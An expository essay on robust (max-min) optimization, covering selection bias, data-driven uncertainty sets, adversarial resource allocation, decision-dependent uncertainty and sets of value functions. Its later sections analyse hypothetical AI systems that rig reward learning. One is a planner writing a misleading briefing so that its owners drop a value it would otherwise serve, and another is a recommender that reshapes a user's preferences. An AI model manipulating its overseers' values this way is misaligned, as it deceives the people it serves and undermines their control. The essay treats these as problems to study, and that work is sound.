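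A linear program usually has its best plan at a corner, where several constraints hold exactly and leave no room for error. The solver also treats every coefficient as exact, so it will balance two enormous quantities against each other for the slightest improvement in the objective. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski then looked for plans that would withstand errors of 0.1%, and these worsened the objective by less than 1% in every problem. This seems to me strong evidence that the search caused the fragility rather than the problems themselves, since sturdy plans that were almost as good had been available all along.

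They found the same pattern in engineering design. They optimized an antenna made of 40 rings to pick up as little as possible from unwanted directions. On a scale where the wanted signal is about 1, the best design lets in 0.018 without errors. But if the ring settings are off by up to 0.1%, it lets in between 97 and 536 in 100 simulated antennas. A robust design using an ellipsoid lets in 0.065 without errors and at most 0.066 with the same errors.

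In another example, they designed an arm of thin bars to be as stiff as possible under one load. The optimal arm used only 12 of the 81 available joints, and by their measure it deformed 17 times as much under a stray load 1% as large as it did under the original load. A robust arm was about 0.2% worse under the original load. The optimal arm had nothing to resist other loads because the objective included only the original one.

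### Why coverage is enough

In all these cases, the search took an estimate as exact. Max-min avoids this, and the proof from the warehouse example also covers a decision that a search has found. Let x̂ be whatever decision the search returns, and u* the true value of the parameter. If u* is in the uncertainty set U, then

f(x̂,u*) ≥ min over u in U of f(x̂,u)

because u* is one of the values over which we took the minimum.

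If coverage holds and the computer calculates the minimum correctly, selection pressure can't break a guarantee about parameters. The guarantee holds whether x̂ was the best of three options or of a trillion, even if the search stopped early or followed a bad method. The right-hand side is the worst-case score that the search is meant to raise, so a longer search can only improve the guarantee. Coverage is still the usual assumption. *The Value of Human Expertise* (Sturt, 2026), for instance, starts from an uncertainty set that someone has tried to make small while keeping the true parameter inside it.

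The proof does allow selection to shrink the margin by which the chosen option beats its worst-case score. Suppose again that every option is worth 0, but now no estimate can be wrong by more than 2, and all errors within that range are equally likely. The worst-case score of an option is its estimate minus 2, so its true value is never below that score. If the decision-maker looks at a single option, its true value exceeds its worst-case score by 2 on average. If she takes the option with the highest estimate out of 3, the average margin is 1, and out of 30 it is only 0.13.

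This example suggests that if a decision came from a wide search, people should be less confident than they often are that the outcome will be better than the worst-case figure. The guarantee still holds, but the outcome may be only slightly better than the guaranteed figure.

### One guarantee for every decision

Errors on a bell curve have no upper limit, so any margin will sometimes be too small. If the decision-maker subtracts 2 standard deviations from each estimate, the result exceeds any given option's true value only 2.3% of the time. But she can't be 97.7% sure about the option she picks if all the options are equally good, because the one with the highest estimate then has the largest error. The margin is therefore too small for her pick whenever it is too small for any option.

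| Options compared | Chance that a margin of 2 is too small for the chosen option | Margin that would keep this chance at 2.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 2.4 |
| 30 | 50% | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 4.1 |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 5.5 |

A guarantee that is 97.7% reliable for each option separately can therefore be worthless for the option that comes out best. She needs a 97.7% chance that the margin is large enough for all the options at once. *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* (Bennouna and Van Parys, 2022) makes this a condition on any robust estimate of cost. With high probability, the estimate must be at least as high as the true expected cost for every decision at once, because otherwise the guarantee would not cover the decision that minimizes the estimate. The last column shows that a fairly small increase in the margin can achieve this. Raising it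 from 2 to 5.5 is enough for a million options, as long as the errors follow a bell curve.

The difference also matters for Bertsimas and Sim's bound on the chance of failure, which requires the errors affecting the plan to be independent and symmetric. Suppose 1,000 crates each weigh 20 kg, and a faulty scale reads 2 kg too low or too high at random. A program that selects the 200 lightest crates will pick ones listed at 18 kg. With the budget of 33.9 that was right for 200 crates, the plan allows for 3,600 + 68 = 3,668 kg, but the real load is 4,000 kg.

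The errors were independent and symmetric across all 1,000 crates, but every error was harmful among the 200 that the program chose. If the scale had been accurate and the crates had changed weight later, in a damp store, the program couldn't have selected for the errors and the bound would have held. Soyster's method is safe either way because it allows for 3,600 + 400 = 4,000 kg, which is exactly what the chosen crates weigh here.

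### Sets built from data

Designers increasingly build the uncertainty set from past observations and then use the same observations to choose the decision. This can be done safely, although it looks like the mistake the program made with the crates.

In *Data-Driven Robust Optimization*, Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus (2013) write a constraint as f(u,x) ≤ 0. They require a set U such that, for any plan x, if the constraint holds for every u in U, then it holds for the real u with probability at least 1 − ε. This must be true for every f that is concave in u, including the weighted sums used in linear programming. Because the requirement applies to any x, it applies to the one that a search finds.

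To build such a set, they start with a statistical test and collect all the probability distributions that it doesn't reject, given the data. These distributions form a confidence region, which contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − α. They then make U large enough for the guarantee to hold for every distribution in the region. If α is 5% and ε is 1%, there is at least a 95% chance that every plan that passes the robust constraint will violate the real one at most 1% of the time.

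The 5% is the chance that the data produce a region that misses the true distribution, and it doesn't depend on the plan. If the region contains the true distribution, the guarantee holds for every plan at once, so the search can use the data without restriction. This is the same argument as the two-line proof, with a distribution in place of a parameter.

The guarantee weakens if the search can also adjust the set. Suppose a plan has ten constraints and the designer will accept a 5% chance that at least one of them fails. She could simply allow each constraint 0.5%, but she could probably get a better plan by letting the computer divide the 5% among them. However, the computer would tend to choose the allowances that look best on this particular sample, including some for which the sample makes the set too small. Bertsimas and colleagues call this an in-sample bias and warn that the guarantee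 may then hold with probability much less than 1 − α. They instead use a single confidence region for all values of the allowance, ε. If that region contains the true distribution, every division of the 5% is safe. Nearly all the sets they propose can be built this way.

None of this helps if the observations are wrong. Bennouna and Van Parys separate error due to a small sample, which shrinks as data accumulate, from error due to noisy measurements and corrupted records, which may not shrink. They point out that a set based on relative entropy works well against the first kind. But if the true distribution is continuous, even slight measurement noise is enough to put that distribution outside the set. The proof then no longer applies, and more data of the same quality doesn't bring the distribution back in.

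### The price of ten variables

A designer can also skip the statistical theory and require the plan to work for every case on record. If the manager wants an order that would have sold out on each of the past 500 days, the largest she can choose equals the lowest daily demand in that period. She then needs to know how often a new day's demand will fall below that order.

Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, answered this for decisions made up of d adjustable numbers. Suppose a program finds the best decision that satisfies the constraints in N random samples. Let V be the probability that this decision violates the constraint in a new sample. Then

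P(V > ε) ≤ sum from i = 0 to d − 1 of C(N,i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. The result, often called the scenario theorem, has several conditions:

- The constraints must be convex in the decision, so that a mixture of two acceptable decisions is also acceptable, and the objective must be linear. (A convex objective can be rewritten as a linear one with an extra constraint.)
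- The samples must be independent, and must come from the same distribution as the cases that the decision will face. This also means that the decision can't change the distribution.
- For any number of samples, the acceptable decisions must fill a region with some interior, and there must be a single best one. A fixed rule for breaking ties can replace the uniqueness condition.

The theorem makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

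With 500 samples, ten variables and an ε of 2%, the sum is about 0.46. So in the worst case there is a 46% chance that the optimized decision will fail more than 2% of the time, even though it worked in all 500 samples. If a decision was fixed before anyone saw the data and fails more than 2% of the time, its chance of working in all 500 samples is less than 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. A perfect record is therefore much stronger evidence for a decision fixed in advance than for an optimized one.

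The sum is the chance that a fixed decision with a failure rate of exactly 2% would fail in nine or fewer of the 500 samples. Optimizing over ten variables is therefore as lenient as testing a fixed decision and allowing up to nine failures.

The proof depends on how few samples determine the answer. With convex constraints and d variables, at most d samples hold the best decision in place, and removing any of the others would leave it unchanged. Consider the hardest case, in which there are always exactly d of these support samples. Suppose the decision they determine has a failure rate of α. The other N − d samples must all be ones that it passes, which has probability (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵈ. Any group of d samples is equally likely to be the support, so averaging this probability over α and multiplying by C(N,d) must give 1. That has to be true for every N from d upwards, and Campi and Garatti show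 that it forces the chance of a failure rate of α or less, for a decision based on d samples alone, to be αᵈ. The chance that V exceeds ε is then

C(N,d) × integral from ε to 1 of (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵈ dαᵈ⁻¹ dα

which equals the sum above. In this hardest case the formula is exact, so no one can improve the bound without adding assumptions.

It also follows that the average failure rate in the hardest case is d/(N + 1), which is 2.0% for ten variables and 500 samples. A 46% chance of exceeding 2% is therefore unsurprising, and comparing it with 0.00004 makes the effect of selection look more alarming than it is. The number of samples needed is a better measure. To be 99.999% sure that the failure rate is at most 1%, a designer optimizing over ten variables needs 2,942 samples, about two and a half times the 1,146 needed for a decision fixed in advance.

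This is favorable, since ten continuous variables offer infinitely many decisions. Convexity makes this possible. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) explains that without convexity, the number of support samples can exceed the number of variables. For example, a single variable could be the position of a plan in a long list of unrelated plans.

For such a list, we can instead add up probabilities. If there are M plans, the chance that any plan with a failure rate above 2% survives all 500 samples is at most M × 0.00004. That is about 4% for a thousand plans, but for a million it exceeds 1, so the bound is useless. With 1,184 samples, the bound for a million plans is again 0.00004. The number of samples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of plans, so even a very large search may need only a manageable number of samples. But M has to include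 every plan the search could have reached with any set of samples, and for a program that writes other programs this number can be astronomically large.

More samples also make this method more cautious, because each one adds a condition that the plan must meet. Bertsimas and colleagues note that if the constraint is linear in u, the plan eventually has to work for every possible value of u, however improbable. By contrast, the sets they build from data shrink as the data accumulate.

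### Correcting the score

Where there is no uncertainty set, researchers have tried to estimate the effect of selection and remove it. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) considers decisions that minimize average cost over a sample. On average, the chosen decision's sample cost is lower than its true cost. This is because its sample cost is no higher than that of the truly best decision, whose sample cost is right on average and whose true cost is no higher than the chosen decision's.

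The usual remedy is to choose the decision using part of the data and score it on the rest, which leaves less data for the choice. Iyengar and colleagues instead derive a formula for the bias and use it to correct the score. They tested this on a 40-asset portfolio with 100 samples, where they had to choose the size of the uncertainty set. The uncorrected score made the portfolios look too good, and splitting the data into five parts made them look too bad. The corrected score was close enough to the truth to identify the best size.

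Corrections like this deal mainly with random error. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that systematic error is harder to remove. They looked at 55 *Management Science* papers from the past decade that reported gains from data-driven decisions. All but two relied on a predictive model to estimate what would have happened under the new decisions. Some defended this reliance by training one model to make the decisions and another, on separate data, to evaluate them.

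Separate data don't help if both models make the same mistake. Machine-learning models usually include a penalty that pulls their predictions towards zero where data are scarce. Both models may therefore predict little harm from an option that is bad but rare in the records, and a search that favours this option will score well on both. Bastani and colleagues construct examples in which the false gain is arbitrarily large, even though the models are accurate on past data, the treatments were assigned at random and the evaluation used a separate sample.

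They also simulated assigning refugees to cities in a world where no method could achieve higher employment than random assignment. The standard evaluation still produced an estimated gain of around 60%. Published estimates for real refugee programmes, made with similar methods, range from 22% to 75%. The real programmes may still raise employment. After the researchers shared their criticism, the team behind one of the original studies set out to establish its gains without a predictive model.

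One way to do that is to look only at refugees who were sent by chance to the city the new method would have picked, and to weight them by how likely that was. Their outcomes in that city were observed, so they don't have to be predicted with a model. But this approach requires knowing the original probabilities, and it leaves most of the data unused. With 20 equally likely cities, only about one record in 20 would count.

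## What changes when the uncertainty responds to the decision?

The proof that a long search can't break a worst-case guarantee takes the uncertainty set as given. The warehouse manager's order affects how much low demand would hurt her, but not how low demand can go. Other decisions do change what can happen. If she raises her price, some customers will stay away, and if she leaves a building unguarded, a thief may notice.

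Three situations are easy to confuse. In ordinary max-min, the set stays fixed and only its worst member varies with the plan, as in the goods lift. With decision-dependent uncertainty, the plan changes the set itself, as a price rise changes the range of possible demand. In the third situation, a real opponent sees the plan and then decides how to do harm. Max-min works better against such an opponent than with a set that changes with the plan.

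### Accidents and arson

Suppose the company has a depot and an annex, and exactly one of them will have a fire this year. Without protection, a fire would do $100,000 of damage at the depot or $80,000 at the annex. The manager has $10,000 for fire protection. Each $1,000 reduces the damage by $8,000 if she spends it on the depot, and by $4,000 if she spends it on the annex.

| Spending on depot and annex | Fire at the depot | Fire at the annex | Average if both are equally likely | Damage if an arsonist chooses |
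|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 and $0 | $20,000 | $80,000 | $50,000 | $80,000 |
| $5,600 and $4,400 | $55,200 | $62,400 | $58,800 | $62,400 |
| $5,000 and $5,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |

If fires are accidents, she should spend everything on the depot. If an arsonist will inspect both buildings and burn the one where he can do more damage, she should spend the same on each. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues found this contrast for any protection with constant returns in *Nature plays with dice* (2009). The best plan against chance concentrates resources on the sites where they achieve most, while the best plan against a strategic attacker spreads them to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site. Neither plan divides resources proportionally, the common practice shown in the middle row of the table.

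The last column is the max-min calculation with a set of two possible fires, so the even split guarantees that damage won't exceed $60,000, no matter who starts the fire or how clever they are. A real opponent doesn't weaken a max-min guarantee if the set already includes everything the opponent can do.

An arsonist does make omissions more expensive. Suppose the manager forgot a fuel store where a fire would do $300,000 of damage. If the chance of an accidental fire there is one in a thousand, the omission adds $300 to her expected losses, but if an arsonist finds the store, it costs her the full $300,000. Guarantees that depend on chance can also fail. Bertsimas and Sim's bound requires independent, symmetric errors, and someone who tampers with the crates can make every error harmful.

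The manager may not know which kind of fire to expect. In this example, the even split has the lower expected damage if the chance of arson is above one in three. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, made a similar comparison for 47 American urban areas and a defence budget of $675 million. If q is the probability that the attacker is strategic, the expected loss from an attack is

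q × (highest expected loss at any site) + (1 − q) × (average expected loss across sites)

where the average depends on how often a non-strategic attacker would hit each site. In their main cases, the plan for a strategic attacker was at least as good as the alternative unless the chance of a non-strategic one was above 73%. The threshold stayed above 58% when they varied the budget, though they acknowledge that it can fall below 50% in extreme cases.

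Shan and Zhuang's model also suggests that Golany and colleagues' contrast depends heavily on constant returns. In their model, each extra dollar spent on a city achieves less than the one before, so spreading the money makes sense even against a random attacker. If that attacker is equally likely to hit any of the 47 areas, the best plan against him is the same as the best plan against a strategic one.

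### Estimates that an attacker can use

Opponents cause more trouble for methods that rely on probabilities. The US Department of Homeland Security assessed terrorism risk by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and the damage it would do. Brown and Cox (2011) argued in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that this method works for earthquakes but not for people who can respond to the assessment.

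Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and an attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work. He carries out the one in the middle. The attacks the experts considered most likely now have no chance of happening. A less confident attacker might instead try whatever the experts think is most likely to succeed. In that case any ranking comes true, even a randomly generated one.

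Past data can also mislead, because they reflect the attackers' earlier choices. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, the attackers had sent nearly all their elite members on type A attacks, so 46% of type A attacks succeeded but only 11% of type B. Based on these overall rates, the defender would naturally strengthen the defences against A. But elite members succeeded 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, while ordinary members succeeded 5% and 10% of the time. If the attackers respond to the new defences by switching to B, each group will succeed about twice as often as it did with A.

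Brown and Cox recommend robust optimization instead. In their main example, plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people at an undefended target, 100,000 at a heavily defended one, and 200,000 if the defender protects both targets lightly. An attacker who knows only these figures chooses B. But he may be able to find out in advance whether a plan would work, and the defender doesn't know how much he can learn. The expected deaths are:

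| Defence | Attacker learns nothing | He learns whether B would work | He learns about both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy at A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 | 612,000 |
| Heavy at B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 | 342,000 |
| Light at both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

The last column assumes that the attacker prefers A when both plans would work. Defending B heavily is best if he learns nothing, but max-min selects light protection of both. If the two plans succeed or fail independently, there is a 72% chance that at least one would work. Light protection therefore limits expected deaths to 72% of 200,000, or 144,000, whatever the attacker learns.

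### Sets that move with the plan

The attacker in that example studies the targets, but the defences don't change what he can do. Nohadani and Sharma (2016), in *Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, consider problems in which each plan x has its own uncertainty set, U(x). The max-min rule becomes

max over x of ( min over u in U(x) of f(x,u) )

A decision can shrink its own uncertainty set. Suppose a $50 survey would narrow the manager's range for demand from 60–140 units to 90–110. At her usual price of $10, she could then order 90 units and be sure of making $310 after paying for the survey, instead of the $240 she could guarantee without it.

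Nohadani and Sharma give an example of choosing a route by road. Any road may turn out up to 50% longer than listed, but the total overrun can't exceed the largest overrun possible on a single road. The nominally shortest route is 95 units long and could reach 127. If the planner can't change the uncertainty, the robust choice is a route of 97.4 units that could reach 110.15. If the planner can cut the possible overrun on one road to a fifth of its original size, the best choice is a third route, with a nominal length of 95.3 and a worst case of 108.1 once its longest road is improved. Without the improvement, its worst case would be 127.3, so a planner who chose the route first and the improvement afterwards would have rejected it.

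This flexibility makes the problem harder to solve. Computers can efficiently solve a robust linear program with a fixed, flat-sided uncertainty set, but Nohadani and Sharma prove that the problem is NP-complete when the set depends on the plan. Their proof encodes a standard logic puzzle as a problem of this kind. Each true-or-false choice narrows the set, and the worst case reaches a certain target only if some combination of choices solves the puzzle.

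A decision can also enlarge the uncertainty set. The manager has never charged more than $10, and believes that each extra dollar could reduce demand by anywhere from 0 to 10 units. At $14, demand could be anywhere from 20 to 140. If a program chooses her price and order but keeps using the old range of 60 to 140, it will order 60 units at every price and always rate a higher price as better.

| Price | Possible demand | Guarantee according to the old range | Real worst case for an order of 60 | Best real guarantee |
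|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 60–140 | $240 | $240 | $240, ordering 60 |
| $11 | 50–140 | $300 | $190 | $250, ordering 50 |
| $14 | 20–140 | $480 | −$80 | $160, ordering 20 |
| $20 | 0–140 | $840 | −$360 | $0, ordering nothing |

If prices up to $20 are allowed, the program will select $20 and report a guaranteed profit of $840, when she could lose $360. With the correct uncertainty sets, the best price is $11.

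The proof from the fixed case still works if the true parameter u* is in U(x̂), the set for the plan that the search returned. But a set fixed before the decision may not contain the demand that the decision leads to. Searching harder then makes the result worse, because the calculated profits are highest at the prices where the old range is most wrong. More sales records don't help if they all come from days when the price was $10. The scenario theorem's guarantee fails for the same reason.

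The manager could use a single set large enough for every price, here 0–140. This is safe, but the max-min solution would then be to order nothing. A better approach is to model the reaction itself, with demand equal to b − s(p − 10), or zero if that is negative, where p is the price, b is between 60 and 140, and s is between 0 and 10. The set for b and s is fixed, so ordinary max-min applies and gives the same answers as U(x). *A Two-Stage Stochastic Facility Location Problem with Endogenous Demand Learning* (2026) describes similar reformulations for random variables. Such reformulations still require knowing how strongly demand might react.

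Rahimian and Mehrotra (2026), in *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity*, tested how much this matters. They chose prices and stock levels for several products, using sets of demand distributions that either moved with the prices or stayed fixed. The moving sets cut the gap between promised and actual costs by up to 65%, and actual costs by up to 11%. Medium to large problems took 2 to 25 times as long to solve with the moving sets. The benefit came mostly from tracking how prices change average demand, and much less from tracking how they change its spread. But the test demand followed the same price formula that the moving sets used, so a company that had to guess the formula would probably gain less.

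### Changing which values count

The set of value functions can also change in response to the decision. The warehouse owners accept both a profit function, 400 − 3x, and a supply function, 5x, for a plan with x pallet spaces of medicine. Suppose the planning program also writes the briefing that the owners read before deciding which functions to accept. If the briefing is accurate, they keep both, and the best worst-case score is 250. If it makes the medicine look unimportant, they drop the supply function, and the program can score 400 by filling the warehouse with snacks.

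Suppose misleading the owners lowers the score by 10 points under both functions. The all-snacks plan then scores 390 for profit and −10 for supply. With an honest briefing, the same division of space would score 400 and 0, so the misleading version is worse under both functions. The program still chooses it, because 390 is more than 250 and the briefing determines which function applies.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows that this can happen when an agent learns its reward function while acting on it. The agent may choose a plan that is certain to be worse under every reward function it is considering. In the paper's main example, a child will become a banker or a doctor depending on what one parent says, and being a banker gives more reward. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the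 child can choose the reward function by choosing whom to ask. The paper calls such a learning process riggable.

A reward-learning process is unriggable if the agent's actions can't change the reward function it ends up with on average. An agent can still manipulate such a process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and it gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins. The process is unriggable because the chance of being rewarded for a white win is 50% either way. But the agent will reverse the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

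The stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, which means that facts outside the agent's control determine the reward function and the agent's actions can only reveal those facts. If both parents are sure to give the same answer, asking either one is harmless. For the warehouse, something that the program's briefing can't affect would have to determine the admissible set.

This looks like the frozen set that failed in the pricing example, but values differ from demand. Profit depends on the demand that follows a price rise, so that demand clearly belongs in the calculation, but it is much less clear that we should judge a plan by the values people hold after the plan has changed them. If the owners' real interests still include the town's supply, the briefing has removed the true value function v* from the admissible set V, and taking the worst case over the new V guarantees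 nothing about v*. If the owners now care only about profit, there is no single v* for the guarantee to cover.

### Whose judgment should count?

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this problem using a model in which an AI system's actions can change a person's reward function as well as the outside world. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, then by the third step converting him produces a higher total than leaving him as he was. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have roughly this objective, because they count each click as it comes.

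Using only Bob's initial preferences would protect him if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he already believes them when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep him believing them even if he later starts to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Serving initial preferences can also lead to change the person regrets. Derek, in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into that life and keep him there.

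Having the system optimize only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem either, because clickbait gets an immediate reward and loses the user's trust later. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either encouraged undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

The most cautious is closest to max-min. It accepts a policy π only if

(expected score of π under R) − (expected score of doing nothing under R) ≥ 0

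for every reward function R that the person could come to have. This would rule out the program's misleading briefing, because the supply function would object even after the owners had dropped it. In Bob's case, though, only doing nothing passes, much as the manager who prepared for every possible price ended up ordering nothing. A more persuasive system can also bring about more reward functions, so any given policy then has more of them to satisfy.

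Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude that "robustness alone collapses alignment into triviality", and propose limiting influence instead of banning it. The system would try to improve people's well-being while keeping certain harms below chosen thresholds. One is conflict between a person's short-term wants and deeper values, and another is how much the person would regret what happened, judging by their final preferences. A limit on regret would not protect Bob, who is perfectly happy as a conspiracy theorist, so the proposal needs a separate limit on how far the system may change him.

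*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues against holding preferences in place, because systems that align users strongly to their past preferences will become steadily more misaligned as society changes. By contrast, *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts what users want towards its own objectives while appearing to serve them.

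How large the limits should be depends on how much AI systems change people, and the evidence is still thin. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changes to the news feed altered the emotions they expressed, which is different from changing their values. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some studies have found lasting effects from AI influence, and calls for more research under realistic conditions. Until there is better evidence, a designer setting such a limit, much like a manager who has never charged more than $10, has little data to base the decision on.

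## When does a search seek out disagreement among value functions?

Suppose from here on that the admissible set V stays fixed and contains the true value function v*. The proof from coverage then guarantees that a plan's true value is at least its lowest score in V, however long the search. But a program doesn't have to choose by the lowest score. Under some other decision rules, a powerful search will favor plans on which the value functions disagree. Max-min does not have this effect, so the common claim that powerful searches favor such plans is not true in general.

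### Three plans

Suppose the warehouse owners accept three value functions, and the planning program has found three plans.

| Plan | v1 | v2 | v3 | Worst | Average | Best | Largest regret | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 15 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 15 | 5 | 14 |
| C | 8 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 6.7 | 8 | 7 | 3 |

Max-min picks A, on which the functions agree completely. If the program goes by the average or best score instead, it picks B, where they disagree most. Minimax regret, which applies Savage's idea of regret to value functions, also picks B. It compares each plan's score with the highest available score under each function, and picks the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest. The highest scores are 15 under v1, 7 under v2 and 6 under v3, so A falls short by 9, 1 and 0, B by 0, 2 and 5, and C by 7, 0 and 1.

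Choosing B isn't necessarily a mistake. If the owners think the three functions are equally likely to be right, and trust the scale, B's expected value of 7 is the highest available. But if v3 is the true function, they get 1 when they could have been sure of 6.

A plan's best score equals its worst score plus the disagreement, so the best-case rule adds a point for every point of disagreement. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise that gives a weight of α to the best score and 1 − α to the worst, which works out as

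worst score + α × disagreement

Max-min is the case where α is 0. In the table, the program picks A if α is below 1/3, C if α is between 1/3 and 4/11, and B if α is higher. So a fairly small amount of optimism is enough to make the program pick the plan with the most disagreement.

Max-min doesn't penalize disagreement itself. A plan that scored 7, 20 and 30 would beat A, even though its disagreement is 23. Max-min avoids disagreement only when one of the functions gives the plan a low score, and if v* is in V, only that kind of disagreement can hurt the owners.

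### A thousand plans

It is easy to rig an example with three plans. Suppose instead that the program generates a thousand, and that each plan's three scores are independent draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the chosen plan then looks like this:

| How the program chooses | Disagreement | Worst score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.7 | −0.8 | 0 |
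| Highest best score | 4.1 | −0.6 | 1.2 |
| Highest average score | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Highest worst score (max-min) | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Expanding the search to a million plans raises disagreement to about 5.6 under the best-case rule and lowers it to about 0.5 under max-min.

Searching for the highest average neither favours nor avoids disagreement here, because the average of three draws from a bell curve is unrelated to how far apart they are. It favours disagreement if very high scores are more common than on a bell curve, since the highest average then usually comes from one enormous score, as it did for B.

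The choice of rule often matters in practice. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) had language models play people in a clinic and rate the importance of patients' waiting time, doctors' idle time and overtime. In 10 of 16 comparisons, the schedule that was best for the average weights differed from the one that was best for the worst weights in a set. In a similar test for an emergency department, where they inferred the weights from the models' choices between pairs of options, the decisions differed in 5 of 6.

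Some of the disagreement in such a set may be noise. In the emergency department test, the models' choices depended largely on which option came first. In the clinic test, letting the models debate their ratings could erase the differences between roles, while averaging the ratings kept them. Such debate would make V smaller without anyone learning more about what patients and staff want.

### Why regret leads to a different plan

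Minimax regret is max-min applied after subtracting the best available score under each value function from every score under that function. If we subtract 15 from every score under v1, 7 under v2 and 6 under v3, max-min picks B too. When the best available score is the same under every function, the two rules always agree. They nearly agree in the thousand-plan example, where the best available score is about 3.2 under each function.

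The adjustment is useful because the zero point of a value function is often arbitrary. Suppose the owners added 10 to every score under v3. The gaps between the plans would stay the same, but the max-min choice would change from A to C, whose worst score would be 7. The minimax regret choice would still be B.

However, regret depends on which other plans are available. Suppose the program finds a plan D that scores 0, 13 and 0. None of the rules we have compared would pick D, but it raises the best available score under v2 from 7 to 13. The largest regrets of A, B and C become 9, 8 and 7, and minimax regret switches from B to C. This is awkward for a program that keeps searching, since any extreme plan it finds may change its choice among the others. Max-min would still pick A.

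### Any plan that is best for someone

A more permissive rule allows any plan that is best under at least one admitted function. Decision theorists call this E-admissibility. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) defines it for sets of probability distributions and notes that the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld preferred it to max-min for sequential decisions. In our table, E-admissibility allows all three plans, because A is best under v3, B under v1 and C under v2.

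The program then needs another rule to break the tie. If it returns the first allowed plan it finds, the result depends on the search order. If it returns the allowed plan with the highest score under any function, it picks B, as the best-case rule does. A designer who requires only that the system act on some reasonable view of what is wanted hasn't specified which tie-breaking rule to use.

The number of allowed plans can also be very large. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, counted the policies that are best for some feasible reward function in randomly generated problems with 64 states. On average, there were about 2 such policies with two adjustable numbers in the reward function, about 10 with four, about 760 with six, and about 6,100 with eight. In the problems with more adjustable numbers, the tie-break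 almost entirely determines which plan is chosen.

E-admissibility can also rule out sensible compromises. When the owners had to divide 100 pallet spaces, the profit function 400 − 3x was highest with no medicine and the supply function 5x was highest with only medicine. Max-min chose 50 spaces for medicine, which E-admissibility would forbid because it is best under neither function. If the owners also admit weighted averages of the two functions, E-admissibility allows every division, because a weight of 5/8 on profit and 3/8 on supply gives them all a score of 250. *Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022) also discusses a milder rule called maximality, which drops a plan only if some other plan is better under every function. Maximality would allow the even split with or without the weighted averages.

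### Unknown attitudes to risk

Operations researchers call the study of such sets preference robust optimization. The functions are usually utility functions, which describe how much a person values different amounts of money. In *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, Armbruster and Delage include every utility function that fits what they know about the person. They may know, for example, that she dislikes all risk, or that her function is S-shaped, which usually means that she avoids risk with gains but seeks it with losses.

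They found that such problems are tractable, and illustrated this with a choice of investments. It helps that, with finitely many possible outcomes, the only unknowns are their utilities. Statements such as "she prefers this lottery to that one" then become linear inequalities, much like the limits on Nature in robust linear programming.

The set of admitted utility functions is often too broad at first, so researchers narrow it by asking questions. Chen, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, look for the amount of money on which the functions disagree most. Suppose an investor dislikes risk, and we set her utility at 0 for nothing and 1 for $100,000. If an extra dollar is never worth more than twice the average dollar in this range, the functions disagree most at $50,000, where utility could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. Their method would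 ask whether she prefers $50,000 for certain or a 75% chance of $100,000. Either answer halves the range, because the utility of $50,000 is at least 0.75 if she takes the certain sum and at most 0.75 if she takes the gamble.

Chen and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, questions like this eventually narrow the set to the true utility function. In their tests, the set shrank much faster than with existing methods. The method deliberately searches for disagreement to choose a question, so a mistake wastes only a little of the investor's time. If a program searched for disagreement to choose her investments, it could lose her money.

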